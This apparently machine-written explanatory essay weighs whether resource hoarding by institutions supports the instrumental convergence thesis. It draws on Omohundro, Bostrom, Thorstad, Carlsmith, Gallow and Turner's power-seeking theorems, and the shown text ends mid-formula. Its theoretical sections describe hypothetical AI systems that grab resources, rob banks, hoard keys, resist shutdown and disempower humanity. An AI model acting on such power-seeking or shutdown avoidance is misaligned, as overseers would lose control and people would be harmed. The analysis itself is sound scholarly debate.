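# Resource hoarding in human institutions as evidence on instrumental convergence

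## What instrumental convergence claims and when resources exceed need

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. Writers on artificial intelligence developed the claim to predict what a very capable machine might do when nobody knows its final goals, but the claim is not specific to machines. Politicians, companies, public agencies, charities and rich people often hold far more money and influence than they seem to need, which raises the question of whether their hoards are evidence for the claim.

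After the Berlin Wall fell, the incomes of most East Germans became far less certain, and after unification their saving rates rose sharply. The saving rates of East German civil servants, who kept essentially the same safe jobs in the merged government, did not. *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth* (Carroll and Kimball, 2006) reports this result from a study by the economists Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln. Money was as useful to civil servants as to other workers, so its usefulness alone does not explain why people accumulate it, and we cannot infer people's goals from their savings alone.

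### What Omohundro and Bostrom claim

Agents can share a means without wanting it for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, gives the example of aeroplane passengers. Nearly all of them have tickets because they wanted to get to another city, not because they like buying tickets.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and influential version of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is the drive to acquire resources. All computation and physical action take space, time, matter and free energy, so having more of them helps with almost any goal. *Rational agents have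 universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot would play better with more computing power, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, even though nobody intended this when giving it the goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) extends the same logic to committees, companies and even bacteria. If that is right, a company's bank balance can be used to test the claim.

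The standard wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he holds that there are several things whose "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers from this that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He has reservations about the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Hardly anyone feels an urge to fill out a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims do it because failing to file brings trouble that would interfere with most other things they want.

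The claim concerns defaults, so a few odd goals, such as a final goal of owning nothing, do not refute it. A means must also serve the agent's goals better than the available alternatives do. For someone who wants to be in San Francisco, paying $20,000 for a ticket is better than staying at home, but as Arbital points out, a $400 ticket would serve the traveller's other goals better. Similarly, a cash reserve gets a company through a bad year, but so does a line of credit, and where credit is cheaper the company has no instrumental reason to build up the cash. Prediction is even harder if, as Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

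### Three grades of the claim

In his sentence, Bostrom infers what agents will do from what would help them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims and adds another about how far the agents will go.

Thorstad uses "Goal Realization" for the claim that certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, for instance, would help both a woman who wants to open a bakery and a man who wants to sail round the world. Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue those means, as the baker and the sailor do when they go to work for a salary. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the strongest claim, that agents will pursue such means far enough to disempower humanity if they succeed. There is no real example of this in everyday life, which is Thorstad's point. A hypothetical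 one would be an employee who is not content with a pay rise and sets out to take over the firm, then every other firm, then the government, so that nobody can ever withhold a salary again.

Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization, because agents usually have several goals. Thorstad, for example, has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs even more support, and Thorstad argues that neither a leading informal argument nor a leading example of the mathematical results called power-seeking theorems provides it.

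An institution's hoard can be direct evidence only about Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is a claim about what would be useful, and it could be true even if nobody saved anything. To find out whether cash would help a hospital, one looks at what the hospital lacks, not at its bank statements. A university that doubles its endowment has not attempted anything on the scale of disempowering humanity, so drawing conclusions about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit from such hoarding would take a long extrapolation.

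A hoard shows that somebody pursued a resource, but Bostrom's idea is that agents pursue resources because resources help them achieve their goals. Evidence for that reason has to come from something other than the hoard.

### When a stock exceeds need

Surplus beyond need here means resources whose expected further help towards the holder's goals is worth less than the cost of getting and keeping them. The test applies to the last pound. If one more pound would be expected to do more good than it costs to get and keep, the holder has no surplus yet, however large the total. People who call a hoard excessive usually compare it with what the holder spends in an ordinary year, which is a poor guide to surplus in this sense. Under Omohundro's related "resource balance principle", a rational system will shift resources among its parts until an extra unit would add the same amount to expected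 utility in any of them. If a reserve counts as one of those parts, the holder should add to it until the next pound would do as much good elsewhere.

Suppose a public body always has 100 to spend, which is enough in nine years out of ten. In the tenth it needs 500, and it cannot predict which year that will be. Holding the extra 400 costs 12 a year, and lacking it in a bad year would cost 300. Since the chance of a bad year is one in ten, the reserve avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 300 = 30 a year. The body therefore gains 18 a year on average by holding the reserve, even though the money sits visibly unused in nine years out of ten.

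An outsider could easily get this wrong. If bad years are independent of one another, an auditor who watches the body for five years has a 59% chance of never seeing it touch the reserve, and over ten years the chance is still about 35%. The reserve would also be worth holding if bad years were rarer than one in ten, as long as they came more often than one year in twenty-five, the break-even rate (12/300, or 4%).

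Now suppose the body keeps saving until it holds 800. At the same rate, the additional 300 costs 9 a year, and the body never needs it. That 300 is surplus, although it looks the same on a balance sheet as the 400 that came before it. It is also poor evidence for instrumental convergence, because an agent that wanted money only for what money can do would have stopped at 500. The more clearly a hoard exceeds need, the less the holder's goals can explain it, so the biggest hoards alone are weak support for the thesis.

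Whether gathering more resources is worthwhile depends on what an agent must give up to get them as well as on how much they help. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check the count repeatedly, though each check would be worth much less than the one before. If the agent gives up nothing to acquire resources and has nothing better to do, no amount is surplus. Bostrom grants that agents that can't acquire resources so easily may often find that gathering more isn't worth the sacrifice. Human institutions are nearly always in that position. For example, when a charity keeps cash, it isn't spending that money on its cause.

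The definition also depends on the holder's goals, and this is where it is easiest to cheat. Bostrom observes that people usually try to acquire far more than they biologically need, and that much of this is for status, friends, mates and influence. Some people may well want above all to be richer than their neighbours, and for them the tenth million is not surplus. But an investigator who can invent a suitable goal for every hoard will never find a surplus, and the idea that resources serve goals can then no longer be tested. It is safer to look at what holders do when their circumstances change.

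### Precautionary saving and option value

Economists have two standard explanations of why holding unused money can be sensible. One is precautionary saving, which means holding resources against needs that might arise. The 400 in the example above is a precautionary reserve.

For households, Carroll and Kimball define precautionary saving as the extra saving that results from knowing that future income is risky. In the standard model, a person saves until another pound would do as much good spent now as kept for later. Risk raises the expected value of a saved pound, because that pound would be worth much more if the person lost their job and only somewhat less if their pay rose. The person therefore saves more.

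The model also helps in judging hoards because it predicts a target level of savings for impatient people, meaning those who would spend at an unsustainable rate if they faced no risk. At the target, their fear balances their impatience. Workers with less than the target save, and those with more spend some of the excess. Risk also affects spending less as wealth grows, because someone with an enormous fortune has little to fear from losing a wage.

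Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until the holder knows more. The OECD describes a close relative, quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. Suppose a charity has 100 and could spend it on building a clinic. The clinic will be worth 160 if the government builds a road nearby and 60 if it does not, and the odds are even. Building today yields 110 on average, a gain of 10. If the charity waits a year for the decision about the road, it can build only if the road is going ahead. It then has an even chance of gaining 60, for an average gain of 30. Waiting is therefore worth 20 more than building now, less any cost of the delay. The charity holds its 100 because it does not yet know the best use for the money, not as a precaution against misfortune.

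Neither explanation covers all the motives people have. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes lists eight motives that lead individuals to save, from precaution to avarice. One is the wish to enjoy independence and "the power to do things", without a clear idea of what things. This is very close to an instrumental goal that would serve almost any final goal. Avarice could lead someone to save the same amount, but Keynes describes it as an unreasonable inhibition against spending as such, which has nothing to do with any further use of the money.

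### Five questions for every case

The East German savers suggest first checking whether the stock varies with uncertainty. If people hold money in case of a bad year, those with more to fear should hold more, and they should let the stock shrink when the danger passes. A stock that rises and falls with risk suggests that its holder has an instrumental reason for keeping it, while one that stays the same whatever the risk suggests habit, a legal requirement or somebody's convenience.

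Economists disagree about how much household wealth is precautionary. Carroll and Samwick, in *How Important is Precautionary Saving?*, attribute between 39% and 46% of the wealth in a sample of American households to differences in income uncertainty, whereas an Italian study that Carroll and Kimball cite puts the precautionary share at only a few per cent. The effect of uncertainty on saving is hard to measure, partly because people who do not mind risk may both take risky jobs and save little. The German case is unusually good evidence because a political upheaval, rather than the workers' own taste for risk, determined whose income became uncertain.

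It also matters whether acquisition slows as the stock grows. A holder with a target slows down as it gets close, which fits Goal Pursuit with limited needs and does not support the idea that agents will keep acquiring without end. If acquisition does not slow, the holder's goals may be so large that more always helps, as with somebody who wants to eradicate a disease. The holder may also give up almost nothing by acquiring more, as in Bostrom's paperclip story, or may have come to want the resource for its own sake. Steady accumulation that badly harms everything else the holder claims to care about suggests that last explanation.

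In the rare cases where the future use of a resource ends on a known date, a sharper test is whether the holder then runs the stock down. Somebody who wanted foreign currency only for a holiday spends the last of it at the airport or changes it back, which suggests they treat it as a means. Holders who keep the resource may have another use in view that outsiders have missed, such as a bequest, or they may be subject to goal displacement, in which a means comes to be treated as an end. Arbital makes a similar point about machines, that a paperclip maker that also valued resources in themselves might keep its materials instead of making paperclips. Humans are especially liable to this because natural selection gave them separate drives, such as curiosity (Arbital's example), for some things that would otherwise be only means. A human appetite for wealth might have a similar origin, in which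 case a miser's fortune would be evidence about evolution more than about what goal-directed agents in general will do.

An organisation is not a single agent with a single set of goals, so a hoard may serve some people's aims and not others'. Keynes noticed that institutions and companies like to secure a gradually rising income partly because it protects the management from criticism, as people seldom distinguish income that comes from accumulation from income that comes from efficiency. This is an agency problem, a conflict of interest between those who run an organisation and those it is meant to serve. A charity's reserve can be surplus from its beneficiaries' point of view and very useful to its director. Such a reserve is not evidence that charities pursue resources for charitable ends, but it might be evidence that directors pursue resources for their own ends. In that case, one has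 to compare the directors' goals rather than the charities'.

A single holder could pass all of these tests and still provide only weak evidence of convergence, which is a claim about agents with different aims. A hundred profit-seeking companies that all hoard cash would add little evidence, because they share a goal. The evidence would be stronger if a church, a trade union and a shipping line that faced similar risks kept similar reserves and drew on them in similar circumstances. If their behaviour differed with their aims, one would need to know the aims to predict the behaviour, and convergence would be of little help. Similar behaviour would not be conclusive either, since the church and the shipping line may follow the same tax rules or take the same accountant's advice. There may also be a selection effect, where the pattern comes from which cases survive or get noticed rather than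 from what each agent chose. For example, many shipping lines may once have held no reserves and gone out of business in their first bad year.

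## The case that institutional hoarding supports the thesis

A political party wants to win elections, a company wants profits, a public agency has laws to administer and a charity has a cause. All of them tend to build up money and influence. Someone who believed in instrumental convergence could have predicted this without knowing what any of them was for, and could also explain why the stocks get so large. The argument goes like this:

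1. Institutions with unlike aims all gather money and influence.
2. They do so because money and influence keep options open, which helps with almost any aim.
3. Most of them face an uncertain future with no fixed end, so they have no obvious point at which to stop.
4. A more capable institution finds more uses for resources, so its stopping point lies further out.

No one appears to have published this as a single argument about institutions. Writers on AI have analyzed the link between power and options in detail and have said a little about capability. Applying their ideas to parties and charities is a reconstruction, as is most of the reasoning about why there is no obvious point at which to stop accumulating resources.

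### Different aims, same means

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an experiment in which agents with opposite aims competed for the same objects. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, and the seekers for seeing the hiders. Neither team earned anything for touching the objects, but both learned to control them. The hiders used blocks to shut the seekers out of their room, the seekers moved a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to grab the ramp first and lock it in the room with them.

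In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders had no direct use for the ramp and took it so that the seekers couldn't use it. Institutions may hold some seemingly idle resources for the same reason, as when a company buys a patent only so that a competitor can't have it. But the experiment is weak evidence about institutions. Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning these AIs were doing. Moving the blocks and ramps could also decide the game, so neither team had much else to pursue.

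Carlsmith also considers the objection to instrumental convergence that most people don't seem to be after power. He replies that whether people seek power depends on how hard it is to get. Hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company, because success is too unlikely to justify the effort, but most people would "walk across the street to pick up a billion dollar check". If he is right, institutions are a good place to look for the effect. A large charity has professional fundraisers, and perhaps a tax exemption, so it can raise another million with much less effort than any of its donors could.

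However, the cheque example shows only that people would rather have money than not when they give up almost nothing to get it. Carlsmith himself calls human behaviour "quite compatible with the instrumental convergence thesis", which is weaker than saying it supports the thesis.

Another objection is that the taste for power, like a miser's taste for wealth, may be a product of human evolution. Carlsmith answers that some versions of this objection neglect the argument for convergence. Institutions are slightly better evidence than individuals here, because a company has no inherited appetite for money, although the people who run it may have one.

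### Why open options help with almost any aim

A political party that holds cash can spend it on canvassers, lawyers or advertisements, but once it has bought leaflets, it can't use that money for anything else. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking" for what the thesis predicts.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this idea mathematically. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the next state depends on that action and sometimes on chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and these numbers represent the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

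They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. As a formula, the power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for s, the agent's current state. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. The optimal value V(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent with reward function R can expect starting from s. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.

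The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s, and a reward it can't affect doesn't measure its control over the future. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over all future steps into something like an average per step. Without it, power would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left road leads only to outcome A. The right road leads to a junction, where the agent can choose between outcomes B, C and D. The agent stays for good in whichever outcome it reaches. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal might assign each state a reward at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The four outcomes are then equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie on the right. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it will turn right three times in four.

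The formula gives the left-hand road a power of 1/2, the average reward at A. It gives the junction a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three random rewards. (This matches the chance of turning right because the average of the best of three draws between 0 and 1 is the same as the chance that a fourth draw falls below it.)

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these put the 9 on A, and the other eighteen put it on one of the outcomes on the right. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if two branches lead to separate sets of states, and the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, then at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. This result doesn't apply when neither branch contains a copy of the other,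 which fits Tarsney's point about the limits of ranking options by power.

### From open options to accumulated resources

The theorem shows that, in environments with the right structure, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues apply a related result to an agent that can be shut down. The agent can't reach any other state after shutdown, so shutdown is worth avoiding for most goals. The same reasoning applies fairly naturally to institutions, since bankruptcy or abolition leaves them with no further options.

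The original results cover only optimal agents that can observe everything relevant in a finite world, so they don't cover charities. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the work to a wide range of decision-makers that need not be optimal, provided they are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing their settings can direct them to different outcomes.

Neither result is about accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, for very patient agents, "optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources", at the expense of other agents. They call this an extrapolation and say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking would disempower others. Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow have questioned whether agents that keep their options open would go on to disempower people.

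The theorem also doesn't explain hoarding by itself. In the model, the agent knows its own goal, and the random rewards represent an observer's uncertainty about that goal. The agent at the fork turns right, picks its favourite outcome and stays there, giving up the other two. An institution that behaved like this would gather money and then spend it. To explain why money sits unspent, we have to add that the institution doesn't yet know what it will want to buy. Keeping the money then has option value, as it does for the charity waiting to hear about the road.

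Seeking more power may be a mistake even when it is available. Turner and colleagues give an example of an agent that can move to a position with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, moving to the more powerful position is best only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals. A charity that can already afford to treat all its patients would be taking a similar detour if it spent a year raising more money first.

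The theorem also counts the goals that favour the larger branch but doesn't measure how much better that branch is for each goal. With random rewards, a junction with nine outcomes has a power of 0.9 and one with ninety-nine has a power of 0.99, so ninety extra options add only 0.09. If acquiring each option reduces the agent's reward even slightly, the agent will stop well before it has them all.

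### Why there may be no obvious place to stop

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can't do this if it is destroyed, so it has a reason to survive, but only until it delivers the coffee. An agent with a longer-term or larger-scale goal also has longer-term or larger-scale instrumental goals. Most institutions have goals of this kind. A political party always has another election to fight, and a charity that relieves poverty is unlikely to see poverty end.

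Patience matters even in the branching example. An agent with a γ of 0 looks only at the next state's reward, so it has no reason to prefer a road that leads to more outcomes later. It turns right half the time, while a very patient agent does so three-quarters of the time.

An open future mainly gives an institution more to lose by closing down. Suppose an institution does 10 worth of good every year. Its total value is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 if its γ is 0.9, and 1,000 if its γ is 0.99. Suppose also that adding another 100 to its reserve costs 3 a year. With a γ of 0.9, this is worth doing only if it cuts the yearly risk of closure by more than 3 percentage points. With a γ of 0.99, a cut of just over 0.3 points is enough. The more patient institution should therefore insure against disasters that are ten times rarer.

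An institution that has saved enough for the more likely disasters can still save for rarer and more expensive ones, and nobody knows how bad the worst could be. Any particular limit on its reserves will therefore look arbitrary, both to the people who set it and to outsiders. There is still a reason to set one, because each additional 100 guards against something less likely than the last and eventually reduces the risk by less than 0.3 points. An open-ended future can explain why a university or a church holds much more than it spends in a year, but it can't justify every reserve, however large.

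### Why more capable institutions may want more

Whether the next pound is surplus depends on what the holder knows how to do with it. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about power. Some choice of lottery ticket would always win, but it would be odd to say that you therefore have the power to win the lottery. So they define a second version of power, which depends on the best policy the agent knows about.

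In their example, an agent chooses between two positions. It can reach two outcomes from the left position, both easy to find, and three from the right, but two of those three each depend on a single action hidden among an astronomical number of others. A newcomer can in practice reach only one outcome from the right, so the left gives it more power (2/3 against 1/2, with random rewards). An agent that differs only in knowing the hidden actions can reach all three outcomes from the right, which raises the power there to 3/4 and makes it the better choice.

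The same might be true of money, though nobody has proved it. A village charity that inherited ten million pounds might run out of uses for it after repairing the village hall, while a foundation with scientists and lawyers on staff could spend the same sum on a vaccine trial and still have other projects to fund. Turner (2022) adds in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that as the power at stake increases, a greater proportion of an agent's possible settings lead it to seek power. In the branching example, if the right-hand road led to 99 outcomes instead of 3, the agent would turn right 99% of the time.

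Ambitions can also grow with the means of achieving them. Ngo and colleagues point out that humans evolved to seek the approval of the people around them, and that many now use social media to seek it from strangers all over the world. Similarly, a charity that starts out helping one town may decide, once it has the staff, that its real purpose is to help the whole country.

The claim that more capable institutions hold larger reserves is probably the weakest part of the argument, because capability also lets an institution manage with less. A company that forecasts its sales well needs a smaller reserve, and a charity that can raise a million pounds in a week doesn't have to keep a million in the bank. Capability leads to larger reserves only when it creates new uses for money faster than it removes reasons for holding it.

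### The comparison between companies and runaway AI

People sometimes cite companies as a real example of the AI that the thesis warns about, though the best-known comparison had a different purpose. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discusses Elon Musk's scenario in which an AI assigned to pick strawberries destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang, a science fiction writer, compares this AI to technology start-ups, which he says all wish they could grow exponentially and destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly. Corporations, in his view, are already "machines that demonstrate a complete lack of insight".

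Chiang wanted companies to behave better, and he thought that fears of superintelligent AI reflect the "inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue". He was not arguing that goal-directed agents in general seek power. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a blog post written in reply, accepts much of his comparison between companies and such AI but denies that it counts against the danger from AI. Its analogy is that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, which is no reason to think nobody will ever build one.

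Chiang's explanation of corporate behaviour also differs from Bostrom's. Chiang says that the people who run corporations are presumably capable of asking whether what they are doing is a good idea, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for it. If market pressure is the reason companies grab so many resources, we would expect charities and public agencies to grab less, because they are under less of that pressure.

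A company's accumulation of money is also not evidence of instrumental convergence if money is its final goal. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) discusses a similar analogy by the novelist Charles Stross, in which profit is to a company what paperclips are to an imaginary AI that turns the planet into them. Political parties are better evidence because, as Slate Star Codex puts it, politics optimises for electability, so a party that gathers money is gathering something other than its goal.

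Carlsmith is more cautious about the comparison. He counts corporations as human agents and says they remain "constrained by human abilities, and guided by human values" in important ways. This makes them a poor model of an alien machine, but they can still be evidence about what agents with different aims do.

### What this view predicts and its rivals do not

Large stockpiles alone can't show that instrumental convergence is the cause, because managers' self-interest, goal displacement and selection effects could also produce them. Nobody seems to have published a list of observations that would distinguish these explanations from instrumental convergence, but the argument above suggests several such observations.

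If the thesis is right, institutions with different aims should build up reserves in similar ways but spend them on different things. A church's reserves should go towards religion, and a trade union's towards its members' pay and conditions. If managers were hoarding for their own benefit, the reserves of both should go towards much the same things, such as better offices and higher salaries for managers.

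Holders should also be willing to accept less money in exchange for flexibility. A charity might prefer an unrestricted gift of 80 to a gift of 100 that it can spend only on a new building. A holder that just liked having money would take the 100. This test does not rule out self-interested managers, who also like flexibility, so it works best alongside evidence about where the money eventually goes.

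If capability matters as the argument says, an institution that learns to do something new should start to hold more resources, even if its income is as secure as before. An institution that was only insuring against bad years would have no reason to change. The comparison has to follow the same institution over time because a selection effect could explain why surviving institutions are rich, but not why one of them starts saving more just after it finds a new use for money.

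Two of the explanations make different predictions about what happens to an institution's stockpile when a serious opponent gives up. If institutions gather resources partly to keep them from opponents, as the hiders did with the ramp, the stockpile should shrink. If managers hoard because it makes their lives easier, the stockpile should stay the same or grow, because the managers are under less pressure to use the money.

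## The case that hoarding has other causes or stops too soon

A museum with £40 million in the bank, and staff who can't think of anything it would need the money for, would be weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than a shipping line that keeps enough cash for one bad year. The museum's hoarding would look more striking, but if the money has no use, its usefulness can't be the reason the museum keeps it.

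Critics can also point out that most people and institutions stop acquiring resources long before they threaten anybody. They can add that if the usefulness of resources were enough to predict catastrophe, we would have expected corporations to destroy the world, and they haven't.

### A dilemma about useless hoards

The museum's money is hard to use as evidence for the thesis, whether or not the money has a purpose. If it has a hidden use, such as buying a painting that comes up for sale once in a century, then it isn't surplus and the museum is just saving carefully. If it has no use, then something other than reasoning about the museum's goals produced it. The trustees may enjoy running a rich museum, a rule may forbid them to spend old gifts, or nobody may have looked at the savings policy for thirty years.

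The dilemma does not apply to careful savers. Their reserves still support Goal Pursuit, but only a version in which agents stop once they have enough. The dilemma does remove from the evidence the enormous, useless hoards that first made the comparison with a runaway AI attractive.

An institution can also hoard because it reasons well from wrong information. The public body in the earlier example pays 12 a year to keep a reserve that would save it 300 in a bad year. It might believe that bad years come once in ten years when they really come once in fifty. The reserve then prevents an average loss of only 6 a year, so the body would do better without it, even though it was pursuing its goals when it saved the money. One can distinguish such a mistake from habit or vanity by showing the body the right figures. If it keeps the reserve anyway, its goals no longer explain the reserve.

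Defenders of the thesis can reply that a useless hoard may be the more frightening kind. Someone who wants money to buy things has less reason to get more as they accumulate it, but someone who has come to want money for itself may stop only when getting more becomes too difficult. Goal displacement would then be another route to unlimited acquisition.

Thorstad describes an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys. It developed the goal of collecting keys alongside the goal of opening chests, and in environments full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doesn't expect the same of more capable systems. He put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which replied that "hoarding keys without using them would be counterproductive". But many misers would agree that money is for spending, and they hoard it anyway. The reply is weak evidence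 about what the model would do with the keys, because answering a question about a game is a different task from playing it.

The reply also changes what the hoard is evidence for. Bostrom's argument concerns means that help with almost any goal, whereas an agent that comes to value a means for its own sake will value whichever one its history happened to reward. In this experiment, that was keys. In another experiment Thorstad mentions, an agent that had learned where trees were plentiful chopped them down as fast as it could and deforested new environments. Agents with different histories would hoard different things, which isn't convergence. Money may be an exception, since it plays a part in so many of people's successes. If so, Goal Pursuit could be true of money for a reason that has little to do with Bostrom's.

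### Why most people stop short

Thorstad hopes for a salary every month, but he would not rob a bank and finds world domination unappealing. All three would give him more resources, so he would want them all if usefulness alone determined what agents do.

Goal Realization doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out whatever else the agent cares about. Suppose a hospital could treat 500 more patients a year by seizing the playing field of the school next door. The hospital's board also cares about the school, the law and the opinion of the town, so it leaves the field alone. A larger seizure would harm more of what the board values, so an agent that pursues a resource in small amounts may never pursue it to a catastrophic degree.

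People also hold back for reasons other than scruples. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him, but he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get. He compares power with birthday candles, supposing he could have either without giving anything up. Both would be useful to have, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will collect candles.

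The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) writes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that taking over the universe would help her love life if it were free, but is so hard and expensive that it is laughable as a step towards almost any human goal. She adds that a system can push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to further it. For example, an AI trying to make Walmart profitable might make plans and forecasts, as a person would, but not invent a technology for manipulating everybody's brains, because its designers gave it a different pattern of behaviour.

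One reply, based on Carlsmith's point that power is hard to get, is that people's restraint may tell us little about agents that could get it easily. Thorstad's bank example removes the question of opportunity by stipulating that he would escape, but he is predicting his own behavior rather than reporting an observation. Grace accepts that a takeover would probably be easier for an AI than for her, but doubts that it would be easier by enough to turn a laughable plan into the best one. She treats how much easier it would be as a quantitative question that needs evidence.

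Gallow is wary of the idea that costs fall as intelligence rises. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says a superintelligence would face low costs is assuming something about its desires. This seems right about harm to other people, which is a cost only to an agent that minds it, but less so about effort. An agent that can earn in an hour what used to take a year gives up less of whatever else it wants to do.

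An AI might also lack the values that restrain people. Thorstad answers that a small fault in its values wouldn't be enough to make it a threat. An AI that cares slightly too much about humans drinking green tea has the wrong values, but it need not be dangerous. An AI would seek to disempower humanity only if it gave far too little weight to the harm, or cared enough about something else to outweigh it. For example, an AI that counted human disempowerment as a loss of a million points might still cause it if that let it make a billion paperclips, each worth one point.

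In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) complains that many arguments describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons not to. An agent could understand those reasons without caring about them. Thorstad grants that someone could argue this, but says they can't just assume it. That demand is fair to anyone who calls catastrophe likely, but less fair to someone who only thinks the risk is worth guarding against.

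A company usually has fewer aims than the people who work for it. If competing values limit how much people acquire, we would expect companies to take things that their managers would be ashamed to take for themselves. Evidence of this would support the instrumental convergence thesis more than evidence of how much money companies hold.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

According to the power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues, keeping options open is optimal under most ways of reshuffling a goal. Thorstad calls this argument "premise shifting", because it deals with open options and shutdown when the worry is about agents that take power from people. Resistance to shutdown would matter a great deal if an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, but the theorem gives no reason to expect an AI to try. Calling open options "power" doesn't help either, because in that sense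 an agent that wants to save the whales is seeking power when it puts itself in a good position to save them.

An older model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), which Thorstad also discusses, deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and at each step an agent decides how much of its resources to use in each region and how much to save. The agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region if it expects to gain more by using the resources elsewhere. Thorstad regards this as a claim about trade-offs that doesn't rest on instrumental convergence. Whether people lose out depends on how much the agent values the region they live in.

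Thorstad uses his Dreamland example to challenge the way the theorem counts options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that agents will tend to enter it. That would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. But if agents would stay out because they notice that one sheep-counting state is much like another, the number of states is a poor guide to their preferences.

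Options matter to an agent only when it cares about the differences between them, and a sophisticated agent would surely notice when it doesn't. A charity wouldn't become more willing to close because the regulator offered it closure certificates in a thousand colours. Money can buy things that really are different, so the example weakens the theorem more than it weakens the everyday claim that money is useful.

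Thorstad also doubts that reshuffled values tell us much about how a real agent will behave. He imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. As with the four outcomes at the fork, 18 of the 24 ways to assign these numbers give the highest one to an option in the larger group, here the three crimes. That doesn't make Thorstad 75% likely to commit a crime. He doesn't think he is lucky to be law-abiding either, because he could not easily have ended up with the reshuffled values.

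How reassuring this is about AI depends on how reliably training produces the intended values, which the theorem doesn't model. Human institutions such as parties, churches and shipping lines have real aims, so if they gather the same means, nobody has to guess which goals were likely. This only partly solves the problem, because people chose all of those aims.

### Gallow's test with random desires

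Gallow grants Bostrom's assumption that we know nothing about the desires of a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia. He asks whether Sia would still be more likely to choose some acts than others.

In Gallow's model, a "world" is a complete way that things might turn out, and each world has a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Gallow draws each number at random, independently of the others. Every world has the same expected number, and its actual number is as likely to be a given distance above that as the same distance below. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by how likely the act is to lead to each world.

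Under these conditions, in any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even when one of them is gathering resources. Only some desires favour gathering resources. If Sia's only goal is to bring you milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay it.

With three or more acts, a bias appears. If the numbers for all worlds follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve), the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

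‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

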